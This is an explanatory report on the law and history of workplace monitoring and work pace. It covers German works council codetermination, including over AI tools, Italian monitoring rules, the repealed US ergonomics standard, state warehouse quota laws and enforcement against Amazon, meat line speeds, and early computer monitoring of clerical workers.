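The scanners stay switched off until step 2 or step 4 produces a result. If the company switches them on anyway, the works council can seek an injunction, which the Federal Labour Court has allowed since 1994. Workers may also refuse orders given without the council's required agreement. Joseph Cooney lost his job at the Watertown Arsenal in 1911 for refusing to be timed, but a German picker in this position could lawfully refuse to use the scanner.

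An employer can breach the works council's rights even when it monitors workers for a good reason. In 2020 a company used camera images to check that workers kept their distance during the pandemic, and sent the files abroad to be anonymised. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE) reports that a labour court found a breach of the council's rights over both monitoring devices and health protection. But the Federal Labour Court held in 2007 that bypassing the council does not by itself stop an employer from using the evidence in a dismissal case, so a worker caught stealing by an unapproved camera may still lose the case.

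### From purpose to capability

Read literally, number 6 covers a device only if its purpose is to monitor people. The Federal Labour Court dropped that limit in September 1975, in a case about the "Produktograph", a recorder attached to production machines. It logged when each machine ran and stopped, so an employer could say that it monitored machines, but the operator also keyed in the reason for a stoppage. The court held that the council had a say if the device was objectively able to produce information about a worker's behaviour or performance, whatever the employer intended. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), a law firm's briefing, notes that the rule departs from the wording of the Act.

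The court had a good practical reason for its ruling, since a purpose is easy to declare and change, and a record of a machine's stoppages is just as useful against its operator whether or not anyone planned to use it that way. But the resulting rule is very broad, because most equipment with a memory can reveal something about the person using it.

In the 1980s the court had to decide whether the rule covered personnel software. Service technicians at Rank Xerox wrote reports on their jobs by hand, and the company wanted to put them into a computer that could compile figures on each technician. In 1984 the court held that processing such data counted as monitoring even though the computer did not observe anyone, because software can combine scattered facts into a picture of a person that no supervisor could assemble. Two years later it applied the rule to PAISY, a payroll and personnel system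 at the car maker Opel that produced reports on individual workers' sick days and unexcused absences. Opel could run the reports only with the council's agreement or a board's award.

In most of the other episodes the law followed the technology by decades, but in Germany the first binding rule came a few years before the method. Legislators chose the general phrase "technical devices" in 1972, and personnel systems spread through German companies in the late 1970s and 1980s. Judges then had only to decide whether each new product fell under that phrase.

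Noerr explains that the court regards the right as defensive, so the council can shape or resist a device that the employer wants to introduce but cannot demand one. This matters when workers want records, for example to prove unpaid overtime.

### The 1973 strike over line work

The Act gave councils no general say over pace, so workers on assembly lines needed a union to negotiate it in a collective agreement. German car makers had used moving lines since Opel's first one in 1924 and relied on them heavily from the 1950s. In October 1973 the metalworkers' union IG Metall struck in the northern part of Baden-Württemberg, home of Daimler-Benz and Bosch. Its demands were mainly about breaks, job times and monotonous work, at a time when most strikes were about pay. A history of German bargaining published by idw, a science news service, describes the result as part of a "qualitative" bargaining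 policy that unions pursued alongside their wage campaigns.

The two sides settled on 20 October. Franz Steinkühler signed for the union and Hanns Martin Schleyer, a Daimler-Benz director, for the employers. Accounts of the agreement usually credit it with a minimum work cycle of 1.5 minutes and a five-minute break every hour. The text of IG Metall's *Lohnrahmentarifvertrag II* (1973) supports the five-minute break but not quite the 1.5-minute minimum.

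| Subject | Rule in the agreement | Binding decision by the conciliation board? |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | At least 5 minutes' recovery an hour, plus at least 3 minutes for personal needs | Minimum fixed in the agreement itself |
| Short cycles | Employer must make jobs more varied, with a stronger duty on new lines and where a cycle is 1.5 minutes or less | Not on the list of disputes for the board |
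| Splitting existing cycles | Not allowed as a rule, unless employer and council think technology and economic pressure require it | Yes |
| Staffing and balance of the line | Employer and council must agree | Yes |
| Number of relief workers | Employer and council must agree | Yes |
| Changes and complaints about job times | Procedure set by works agreement | Yes |

A one-minute cycle therefore remained lawful. A cycle that short strengthened the employer's duty to combine or enrich tasks, but the agreement did not send disputes over that duty to the board. The ban on splitting existing cycles was probably the firmer protection. At Lordstown, where the cycle was about 36 seconds, GM reorganised by adding operations to jobs, so the German staffing rule would have been more useful there than the 1.5-minute provision.

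The rest minutes directly raised labor costs. For example, on a line with 65 stations and one worker at each, eight minutes off per hour leaves each worker available for 52 minutes. Keeping every station staffed takes 3,900 minutes of work an hour, or 75 people, so the company needs ten relief workers unless it stops the line. The actual increase was smaller where companies already allowed some of this time. Companies could also count interruptions as recovery time if these came regularly after strain and demonstrably gave workers a rest.

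The rules on time study addressed many of the old American complaints. Workers had to have at least 24 hours' notice before anyone timed them with a hand-held device, which ruled out Taylor's notebook with a hidden watch. The observer had to record the conditions in permanent ink and in enough detail for someone else to repeat the study. Recording devices needed the council's agreement, and filming also needed the written consent of the people filmed. A trained worker had to be able to reach the standard without extra effort, regardless of sex or age. Observers still rated a worker's speed by eye, which left room for the personal judgement that Hoxie had criticised, but the agreement gave the council a way to challenge the result.

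If a challenge did not lead to agreement, the conciliation board decided, and the worker earned his previous average in the meantime. At GM the union had to accept a disputed standard or strike. In exchange, German workers gave up some leverage, because a union may not strike over matters that a current agreement already settles. A neutral chair probably helps a small group with a bad job time more than a strike that the national union would have to authorise.

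The agreement applied to manual workers in the metal industry of one region, and only IG Metall members had a legal claim to its terms. Few other regions copied it. The hourly rest survived, and people in the industry still call it the *Steinkühlerpause* (Steinkühler break). The lag was about 20 years, close to the American 17, if counted from the 1950s, when moving lines were in wide use.

### Italy's rule and the European principle on pace

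Italy had restricted the monitoring of workers two years before West Germany. Article 4 of the Workers' Statute, passed in 1970 after the mass strikes of 1969, banned audiovisual and other equipment meant for watching workers from a distance. If equipment needed for production or safety could also be used to watch workers, the company had to reach agreement with the union representatives in the workplace. If they refused, it could apply to the labour inspectorate. Breaking the rule was a criminal offence.

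From the start, Italy banned devices intended to monitor workers and required consent for devices merely capable of it. Germany never banned either kind, but its courts widened the consent rule until it was as broad as Italy's. If the two sides disagree, a public official decides in Italy. In Germany a board decides, and most of its members come from the company and the union side, so they are more likely to know the work.

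In 2015 the government of Matteo Renzi rewrote article 4 and removed the flat ban from its text. Companies may now install, for reasons of organisation, safety or the protection of company property, equipment that can monitor workers, but they still need union agreement or official permission. Devices that record attendance and the tools a worker uses to do the job need neither. Employers may use the resulting data for any purpose connected with the employment, including discipline, if they have told workers how the monitoring works and have followed privacy law.

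The exception for tools is the important change because a laptop, phone or warehouse scanner is both a work tool and the most detailed monitor in the building. Italy's labour ministry said in 2015 that the exception no longer applies if the employer adds software to the tool to check on the worker. That rule is sensible for a phone with a tracking app, but it is hard to apply when the work software keeps the log as part of its ordinary functions. The German test covers both cases. Eurofound (2021), the EU agency for living and working conditions, distinguishes monitoring, which is generally limited to work, from surveillance, which is more intrusive and also gathers information unrelated to work. The tool exception handles this distinction poorly because the same phone can do both.

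European Community law began to address the pace of work in 1989, with the framework directive on health and safety (89/391). Article 6 requires employers to adapt work to the individual, with a view to "alleviating monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate" and reducing its effect on health. The Working Time Directive of 1993 repeated the idea and linked it to breaks. A 1990 directive on screen work barred employers from using software to check on workers without their knowledge.

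The work-rate principle covers far more people than the 1973 agreement, since it binds employers in every member state, with or without a union. But it contains no number, so an inspector relying on article 6 alone has to argue that the employer could have designed the job better, while an inspector in Stuttgart can check whether a worker had five minutes' rest in the hour. The principle has mainly required employers to consider pace when assessing risks, and national governments decide how much more to require.

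### AI tools

In 2021 the German parliament amended the Works Constitution Act to mention AI. A works council may call in outside experts at the employer's expense when it needs them, and employers used to dispute whether it did. The Act now treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, although the two sides must still agree on the expert and the fee. Employers must also tell the council about plans to use AI in working procedures. Under the 1972 wording, councils could already veto AI that could monitor workers. The amendment added no further veto, but it made it easier for councils to understand what they were being asked to approve.

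In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT and similar tools. Employees used the tools in a web browser with private accounts, so the employer could not see what they did there, and a works agreement already covered the browser. The court's reasoning suggests a different outcome for company accounts with logs that managers can read, which is now the more usual way for firms to buy such tools.

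A railway company planned to merge departments and introduce new software modules, which would lead to dismissals and transfers. German law requires a company to negotiate with its works council before a restructuring of this size, but a conciliation board can only mediate on whether the restructuring goes ahead. The council wanted the same board to decide on the AI systems too. The regional labour court in Cologne refused on 31 August 2026, according to Albrecht's report on the judgment, *Klare Grenzen für die Schlichtung bei KI- und Digitalisierungs-Umbau im Betrieb* (2026).

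The judges accepted that the AI systems would probably give the council codetermination rights, but the systems were part of the restructuring. If the board could make a binding decision about them during the talks, one side could use that decision to force the restructuring through or to block it, which the law on restructuring does not allow. It is certain which systems the company will use only after the talks have succeeded or failed, and a court can then appoint a board to deal with them.

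The distinction resembles the one Justice Stewart drew in the Fibreboard case, between business decisions at the core of the company and their effects on working conditions, and it has the same practical drawback. By the time the council can insist on a decision about the software, the company may have merged departments and dismissed people on the assumption that the software will do their work. The council still has real power to limit what the system records and how managers use it, but it will be negotiating over a system the company can no longer easily do without.

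### The complaint about delay

Employers say that the rule is too broad and slows them down. Ius Laboris, an international alliance of employment law firms, says that 80 per cent of IT applications can reveal something about users' performance or behaviour, and reports a warning that German companies risk falling behind foreign competitors. The Federal Labour Court has made no exception for trivial cases. In 2018 it held that a council had a say even over recording attendance in an ordinary Excel spreadsheet. According to dpa-AFX's news agency report *Arbeitgeber* (2026), employers asked in September 2026 for limits on councils' involvement and faster procedures, to give them more freedom in crises and restructurings.

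Part of the delay is built in, because the employer cannot use the device until there is an agreement. To shorten the delay, the law gives the labour court two weeks, or four at most, to appoint a board's chair. Large companies can also negotiate in advance. At Deutsche Telekom, the works council agreed a framework under which management consults it before buying digital tools and sets out its plans for the next two years, so that the two sides do not have a new dispute over each product.

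Broader evidence gives little support to the idea that councils keep technology out. Among more than 21,000 European establishments, those with elected worker representatives were more likely to use digital monitoring than those without, even when comparing firms just above and just below the size at which the law provides for representatives. A likely reason is that workers resist a system less when someone they elected has negotiated limits on it. *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a research review by Jäger, Noy and Schoefer for the Economic Policy Institute, found that codetermination had small positive effects or none on firms' performance. Much of that research is about workers' seats on company boards, though, and neither finding shows how long software projects are delayed. Employers may well be right that councils delay particular projects but wrong about the effect on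 the economy.

Works councils seem to affect the form monitoring takes. Holger Schott, a works councillor at the vehicle parts maker ZF Wabco, told IG Metall that his council uses its right to rule out performance monitoring from the beginning, because workers treat a helpful machine differently if they fear it is also watching them. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers, summarised by TUAC (2025), the unions' advisory committee to the OECD, found that 90 per cent of American firms used algorithmic management tools, against an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The gap was much wider for monitoring what workers say to one another, at 55 per cent against 6 per cent. Codetermination cannot explain the whole difference, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also applies in all four countries. But the pattern is consistent with rules that let employers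 adopt the tools while restricting the most intrusive uses.

The OECD has also tested consultation in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025). Workers from three German manufacturing firms used a simulated algorithmic management system whose design could be changed in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then had to find a design they could all accept. They agreed on designs that they judged would keep the productivity gains and make the work better.

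*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving jobs. This slightly overstates the result, because participants judged that a design would preserve the gains, which is weaker evidence than running it in a factory for a year. The study covered three firms in one sector, and Milanez recommends repeating it with more people, in other industries and countries. German managers also know that a works council can take a monitoring system to a board whose decisions are binding, so they have a reason to compromise that managers elsewhere may lack. Aloisi and De Stefano's proposal takes account of this by calling for bargaining over the introduction and design of such systems. They think that telling workers shortly before installation gives them no real influence.

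Councils cannot supply this everywhere, because most private-sector employees do not have one, and a small council may struggle to judge a complicated system even with an expert. Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that councils are doing their best to limit the risks of AI but will need standards set above company level. The national employers' and union federations are unlikely to set such standards together soon. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that in December 2026 they agreed a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but could not agree on codetermination.

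## Injuries from work pace: the US ergonomics rule and warehouse quota laws

German works councils and American unions negotiated over pace. A safety regulator can instead treat a fast, repetitive job as a hazard, like an unguarded blade or toxic dust, and require employers to control it even where workers have no elected representatives. The US government tried this once, with an ergonomics standard that took effect on 16 January 2001. President George W. Bush signed its repeal 63 days later. Since then, most new rules have come from the states, chiefly for warehouses.

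### An injury without a standard

Repetitive strain injury is a loose name for damage to tendons, nerves and muscles that builds up when someone makes the same movements many times without enough time to recover. Force, awkward postures, cold and vibration make it worse. The best-known form is carpal tunnel syndrome, in which swelling presses on a nerve in the wrist and makes the hand tingle, go numb and weaken. American regulators use the broader term musculoskeletal disorder (MSD), which also covers back injuries from lifting.

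The effects can last for years. In 2024 Wajdy Bzezi, who picked items from a metal shelf at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse in New York City, woke up unable to open his hand. A doctor told him he had trigger finger, in which a tendon catches and the finger sticks. He could not work for nearly a year and a half and lost two apartments, according to *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, an article from Open Society Foundations, which funds his union.

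The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created a federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and gave it two years to adopt existing industry and federal standards without the usual hearings. Those standards covered machinery, falls, fire and chemicals, but nobody had written one for repetitive work, so OSHA had none to adopt. A rule on repetitive work was also hard to draft. An inspector can check solvent levels in the air against a limit, but strain depends on the combination of speed, force, posture and rest, differs between people, and can come from a hobby as well as a job.

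Where no standard covers a hazard, the Act's general duty clause still requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

### The meatpacking cases

OSHA first used the clause against repetitive work on a large scale in meatpacking. By the 1980s a slaughterhouse line worker might make the same one or two knife cuts thousands of times a shift, in the cold. In 1987 OSHA proposed fining the meatpacker IBP about $2.6 million for leaving more than 1,000 injuries out of the records at its plant in Dakota City, Nebraska. The next year it proposed another $3.1 million fine there for exposing workers to repetitive strain, and a $4.3 million fine against John Morrell in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Each company eventually settled for just under $1 million and agreed to start an ergonomics programme, which would redesign jobs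 and tools to fit workers.

In 1990 OSHA published voluntary guidelines for the whole meatpacking industry, advising plants to study jobs for risk, change the risky ones, treat injuries early and train people. Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole promised a binding standard that would also cover other industries.

In the government's statistics, the number of illnesses from repeated strain rose from about 23,000 in 1981 to 332,000 in 1994. Part of the rise probably came from better record-keeping, since the IBP case had shown employers how much leaving injuries out could cost them.

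### Eight years of rulemaking

OSHA asked for comments on an ergonomics standard on 3 August 1992. Several budget acts in the 1990s then forbade it to spend money on issuing one. Congress had once used the same method to help the arsenal workers, but this time it sided with employers. When another such clause appeared in 2000, President Bill Clinton vowed to veto the bill, according to the timeline in Relias Media's *In a flash, Congress kills ergo legislation, ending decade of OSHA action*.

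OSHA's November 1999 proposal covered 27.3 million employees (OSHA 1999). The hearings drew 714 witnesses and produced 18,337 pages of transcript. The final standard came out on 14 November 2000, a week after the presidential election, and covered 102 million employees, according to *Department of Labor, Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2000), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The standard set no maximum speed for any job and instead used a trigger to determine when employers had to act.

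1. The employer told workers what MSDs were and how to report them.
2. A worker reported an MSD that needed medical treatment, lighter work or time off, or whose signs had lasted seven days.
3. The employer checked the job against a screening list. Repeating the same motions every few seconds for more than two hours at a stretch was enough to put a job on it.
4. If the job was on the list, the employer had to fix it, either quickly, where the problem was isolated, or through a full programme of analysis, redesign and training.
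5. For up to 90 days, a worker moved to lighter duties kept full pay, and one whom the employer sent home kept 90 per cent of it.

An employer could meet the duty by slowing the line, rotating people, adding breaks or buying better tools. Employers kept the right to direct work but had to pay when jobs hurt people.

### The dispute over cost

OSHA expected the standard to cost employers $4.5 billion a year and bring $9.1 billion in benefits. The cost came to about $700 per workplace and about $250 per problem job, according to the agency's summary in Water Online (2000).

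OSHA based the benefit on the 4.6 million musculoskeletal disorders it expected the rule to prevent over ten years. It assumed that half would have been reported, and that preventing each of these would save $27,000. The other half would have gone unreported, and OSHA valued these at $7,000 each because it thought them milder. The total is about $78 billion over the decade, or $7.8 billion a year, somewhat less than the figure OSHA published. The reported cases alone account for $6.2 billion a year, so if OSHA was right about costs, the rule would have paid for itself even without counting the unreported injuries. The savings included lost output, lost taxes and the handling of claims, but not pain.

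Opponents attacked the rule's cost, which business groups put at $18 billion to $120 billion a year, according to California Healthline's *OHSA, Business Spar Over Cost of Ergonomics Regulations*. EHS Today's *Group Says Ergo Rule Will Cost $91 Billion Each Year* (2000) reported that the Employment Policy Foundation, a business-funded think tank, had surveyed safety managers at Fortune 500 companies and reached an average estimate of $91.4 billion. D. Mark Wilson's *OSHA's Ergonomics Rule* (2000), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, pointed out that OSHA had at first left out state and local governments, which added $497 million. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported the manufacturers' association's claim that Clinton's own Small Business Administration put the cost at 2.5 to 15 times OSHA's figure.

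| Estimate | Cost per year | OSHA's $9.1 billion benefit minus the cost |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA, final rule | $4.5 billion | +$4.6 billion |
| Small Business Administration, low | about $10.6 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| Small Business Administration, high | about $63 billion | −$54 billion |
| Employment Policy Foundation | $91.4 billion | −$82 billion |

All the estimates except OSHA's are for the 1999 proposal, which the agency later changed. The Foundation's survey is poor evidence because it asked people at the largest companies to predict the cost of a rule that business was fighting, then applied their answers to firms of every size. But a cost far below $91 billion would still have supported the opponents' case. If the rule cost a little more than twice what OSHA expected, the cost would have exceeded OSHA's own estimate of the benefits, and another federal agency thought a cost that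 high was possible.

### The repeal

Opponents, including the American Hospital Association, sued as soon as the standard came out. The association argued that the standard had no scientific basis. In January 2001 a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that the evidence did link certain kinds of MSD to work, and that redesigning jobs could help. The courts never had to weigh that report, because Congress repealed the standard first.

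Congress used the Congressional Review Act of 1996. *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* (Rosenberg 2003) describes the Act as the first expedited procedure that let Congress cancel almost any federal agency's rule. A resolution needs a simple majority in each house, and the Act limits Senate debate, so a minority there cannot block it. The resolution also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In practice, the Act threatens rules that a president issues late in a term and a successor from the other party inherits.

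Congress had never before used the Congressional Review Act to overturn a rule. The Senate voted 56 to 44 to repeal the ergonomics standard on 6 March 2001, and the House voted 223 to 206 the next day, as ISHN's *It's all over for OSHA's ergo rule* reported. John Sweeney, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, said injured workers had been "drowned out by the predatory demands of corporate greed". Bush (2001), in *Statement on Signing Legislation To Repeal Federal Ergonomics Regulations*, said when he signed the resolution on 20 March that the rule would have cost billions of dollars for "uncertain benefits". Employers would have had until October 2001 to begin complying, so OSHA never enforced the standard.

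Opponents also had an objection unrelated to cost. In the House debate, as printed in the Congressional Record, one speaker complained that the rule set up a second system of workers' compensation alongside those of the states. The complaint had some merit, since OSHA wanted workers with one class of injury to receive 90 per cent of their pay, well above what the state schemes replaced. The agency wanted this because workers who expect to lose pay tend not to report an injury in its early stages, and the whole standard depended on reports.

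After Congress cancels a rule under the Review Act, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The law firm Haynes Boone's *OSHA Ergonomics Rule Repealed* (March 2001) warned that this could prevent any similar programme in future. The Act doesn't define the phrase and restricts review by the courts, so OSHA cannot find out in advance how different a new rule would have to be. A standard for one industry, without the pay guarantee, would probably be different enough. But the first attempt took more than eight years, and few officials would spend that long on a rule that might be void.

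Supporters of the repeal told the House that the Labor Department could try again, and that the new Secretary, Elaine Chao, intended to pursue a comprehensive approach, including new rulemaking. In 2002 Chao instead announced voluntary guidelines for particular industries. OSHA has not proposed another ergonomics standard.

### What is hard to prove under the general duty clause

The repeal left OSHA relying on the general duty clause, as it had in the 1980s. To win a case under the clause, OSHA must prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that the employer had a feasible way to remove or materially reduce it. Cases about work pace tend to fail on the last requirement.

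In the late 1980s OSHA cited a Pepperidge Farm biscuit factory in Downingtown, Pennsylvania, for both heavy lifting and repetitive handwork. In 1997 the commission that hears appeals against OSHA accepted that repetitive motion could be a recognised hazard, and it upheld citations over the lifting. It threw out those over the handwork because OSHA had not shown what more the company could feasibly have done. Slowing a line or adding people reduces strain, but OSHA had to prove at each plant how much it would help and that the business could manage it. Under the 2001 standard, the employer would have had to find feasible measures itself once the trigger was met. Fines under the clause are also small, at roughly $16,500 for a serious violation.

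The Amazon cases show how much OSHA can still do under the general duty clause. In 2023 it cited several of the company's warehouses for exposing workers to back injuries and other musculoskeletal disorders through frequent lifting, twisting and long hours. In December 2024 OSHA and Amazon settled ten of these cases together. Amazon paid $145,000 and accepted ergonomic commitments across its American warehouses, and OSHA withdrew most of the citations. The settlement did not limit the pace of work. Agreements of this type usually run for two or three years, so this one is at or near its end.

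A few states had ergonomics rules of their own. California's 1997 rule applies only when at least two people doing identical work develop a diagnosed injury within a year. Washington adopted a stricter rule in 2000. Voters repealed it in 2003, but the legislature restored a limited power to make such rules in 2023.

### Injury rates in warehouses

Warehouse scanners give the employer a time study of everyone, all day.

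The Strategic Organizing Center, a group of American unions, has compared Amazon with the rest of the industry using the injury reports that companies file with OSHA. It calculated that Amazon's warehouses had 6.6 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2022, compared with 3.2 at other warehouses. An injury counts as serious if the worker needed time off or lighter duties. Amazon disputes the comparison, and has argued that its count is higher because it records injuries more thoroughly than other firms and readily moves hurt workers to light duty. It has also argued that its overall recorded injury rate fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023.

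Both arguments have some force, and a gap between companies can't by itself show that pace caused the injuries. Better evidence came in December 2024, when the staff of a Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders reported that Amazon's own teams had linked speed to injuries in 2020 and 2021 and had proposed changes that managers did not adopt. Amazon answered that the earlier study used a flawed method and that the senators had relied on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes.

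### How a quota law works

California passed the first warehouse quota law, AB 701, in 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2022. It applies to companies with at least 100 workers in one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. An earlier version would have told the state's safety agency to write a standard for work under quotas, but legislators took that out, and the law as passed mainly requires companies to disclose their quotas.

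The employer must give each worker a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks or items required, the time allowed, and the discipline that may follow if the worker misses it. Taylor did this voluntarily when he gave workers a written task for the next day. A quota is unlawful if it prevents a worker from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet (including the walk there) or following safety laws. The employer may not discipline anyone for missing an unlawful quota or one it never disclosed.

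Suppose the quota is 300 scans an hour over eight paid hours, or 2,400 scans a shift. A worker takes two ten-minute rest breaks and two eight-minute trips to a distant toilet, which leaves 444 minutes. She now has to scan 324 an hour to meet the quota. If she scans 300 an hour, she finishes with 2,220 and gets a warning. If she cannot sustain 324, she can meet the quota only by skipping breaks, which makes the quota illegal. The company can fix this by leaving the 36 minutes out of its calculation, which amounts to Taylor's allowance for rest.

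A worker who suspects such a quota can ask for its written description and her own speed data for the last 90 days, and the employer has 21 days to respond. She can then complain to the state's Labor Commissioner or sue for an order that suspends the quota and reverses the discipline. If the company punishes her within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation. This process is quicker than the grievance at Otis Elevator and doesn't require a union. But she gets only her own data, not the reasoning behind the quota, so she can show that it cut into her breaks but will struggle to show that 300 an hour is unsafe for human wrists.

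New York and Minnesota followed in 2023, Washington in 2024 and Oregon in 2025 (Littler, *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*). Connecticut's governor signed a quota law on 3 March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Connecticut's Lamont Signs Bill Limiting Warehouse Worker Quotas*, 2026). Rhode Island became the seventh state later that year, and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the employment firm Ogletree. The Teamsters (2026), a union that represents many warehouse and delivery workers, celebrated the Rhode Island vote as a check on Amazon.

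Under the 1970 Act, a federal standard displaces state rules on the same hazard unless the state runs its own approved safety programme. New York, Connecticut and Rhode Island have no such programme for private employers, so the 2001 repeal of the federal ergonomics standard left them free to write their own rules. In 2024 New York added a law that requires large warehouse companies to assess jobs for strain and reduce the risk, much as the repealed standard would have.

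### Enforcement against Amazon

California's Labor Commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, wrote to more than 1,000 employers and offered those violating the state's warehouse quota law a chance to comply. Amazon "declined to engage", she said, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. In May 2024 her office fined the company $5,901,700 for violations at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024). The fine covered 59,017 violations at $100 each and was the largest under the law up to then.

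Amazon answered the charge of failing to disclose quotas by saying that it had no fixed quota and judged people over a long period, in relation to how others at the site were doing. García-Brower said this peer-to-peer system was exactly what the law existed to prevent. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California* describes a worker who got a written warning for missing the target by one point without knowing what the target was.

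A relative target is hard to fit into a disclosure law. If software flags the slowest 5% of workers and everybody speeds up by a tenth, it still flags 5%. No employer can print that threshold in advance, because it depends on how fast the other workers go that day. The employer could still disclose the method and, at the start of each shift, the current figure. If the courts accept Amazon's argument, other employers can escape the notice rule by ranking workers against each other. SHRM's *Amazon Fined $5.9M for Alleged Violations of Warehouse Quotas Law* reports that Amazon appealed the citations, and no decision seems to have been published.

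The unions at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse in New York, where about 6,000 people work, say that the company has sidestepped the state's quota law and ignored the 2024 injury law. A coalition wrote to the state's labor department on 6 October 2026, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). The department opened an investigation in early November, when the quota law was more than three years old.

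### Line speeds in meat plants

The US Department of Agriculture does set numerical limits on pace in one industry. Its Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) caps the speed of slaughter lines to let inspectors look at every carcass, not to prevent injuries. For market hogs the cap is 1,106 an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds.

In 2019 FSIS lifted the cap for plants that joined a new inspection system. The meat workers' union sued, and in March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota struck down that part of the rule because the agency had invited comments on worker safety and then failed to consider them. In 2022 six plants, which slaughter about 19 per cent of the country's market hogs, got waivers to run at 1,206 to 1,450 hogs an hour while researchers studied 574 of their workers.

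Their study, published in January 2025, found that the risk of MSDs had fallen or stayed the same at five plants and risen at one, according to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026). The number of pieces each worker handled per minute mattered more than line speed. At 1,450 hogs an hour, a station that had ten people at the old cap needs thirteen to keep each person's load about the same. Car workers at Lordstown had also faced heavier individual loads when GM cut staff but kept the line speed the same.

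Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins announced in March 2025 that the waivers would continue. According to RFD-TV's *Ag Sec. Rollins takes new actions to reduce burdens*, she claimed that studies had proven no link between processing speeds and injuries. The hog study supports only the narrower claim that a faster line need not hurt more people if the company adds staff, which the law does not require.

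In February 2026 FSIS proposed to abolish the line speed cap for hog plants in the new system and let them choose their own speeds as long as they keep food safety under control. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* would allow chicken lines to run at up to 175 birds a minute. Both proposals would drop the requirement that plants confirm each year that they monitor conditions for their workers. FSIS says it has no authority over those workers' safety, which is OSHA's responsibility. Congress cancelled OSHA's ergonomics standard in 2001. The Safe Food Coalition objected in its *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) that the hog proposal would remove the cap without putting any other safeguard for workers in its place. Comments closed on 20 April, and FSIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The six hog plants keep their waivers until it does or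 drops the plan.

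## Computer monitoring in the United States: a bill that failed

Warehouse quota laws let employers record every scan, but regulate what they demand based on those records. In the early 1990s Congress considered a bill to restrict the recording itself. Employers had attached keystroke counters to typewriters since the early 1900s, but computers could count continuously and at almost no cost.

### Keystrokes, calls and listening in

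The fullest account of the early systems is *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technology. Data-entry systems counted each operator's keystrokes and errors, and insurers' software counted the claims each clerk finished. In call centres, the machine that distributed incoming calls also logged when each call arrived, how quickly the worker answered, how long the caller spent on hold and when the call ended. The supervisor's screen showed who was talking and who was on a break.

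In one sample report, based on a supplier's 1982 manual, a worker named Jerry handled six calls, averaging 84 seconds each, and another, Susannah, handled five, averaging 120 seconds. If the company expected an average of 90 seconds, Susannah would fail, and the report would not show whether her callers had harder problems.

Supervisors also listened to calls, a practice known as service observation. Telephone companies had done this for more than 80 years, but the new equipment was silent, without the click or drop in volume that an observer on the older equipment often caused.

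Directory assistance combined most of this. The computer sent the operator the next call as soon as the line was free and timed how long she took to find the number. A synthesised voice then read out the number, so she had moved on before the caller could thank her.

Employers used the figures to plan staffing and find bottlenecks, and some workers preferred them to a supervisor's opinion. A review of 42 workplaces found that people performed better in every case when they got objective feedback on their own work, though the feedback did not always come from a computer.

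### What the 1987 study found

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that employers based part or all of their evaluations of four to six million clerical workers on computer statistics, and perhaps those of another one or two million professional, technical and managerial staff. It admitted that nobody had reliable figures. Its consultant, Alan Westin, thought employers monitored and evaluated 20 to 35 per cent of the clerical workers who used computer terminals. The agency must have applied those percentages to some 17 to 20 million people, roughly the whole clerical workforce, to get four to six million. Many clerks still had no terminal, so the estimate was probably too high.

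The evidence on stress was suggestive but weak. The working women's organisation 9 to 5 surveyed readers of four women's magazines in 1984. Among respondents who said a machine measured, watched or controlled their work, 49 per cent called their jobs very stressful, against 33 per cent of all respondents. The gap was similar for production standards, with 48 per cent of women who always worked to them calling their jobs very stressful, against 29 per cent of those who never did. Almost half the women with production standards also had a computer measuring their work, so the survey could not separate the effect of being measured from the effect of having to meet a quota. Its respondents were also self-selected. A study of telecommunications workers found no direct link between monitoring and illness, but monitored workers had less control over their jobs, and other research linked low control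 to illness.

The agency set out three options for Congress.

- Do nothing for now and leave monitoring to employers and unions, perhaps while making it a compulsory subject of bargaining or arbitration.
- Pay for research to settle whether monitoring damages health, and regulate it if it does.
- Fill gaps in the law, either with general rights at work or with narrow rules, such as a right for workers to see and correct their records.

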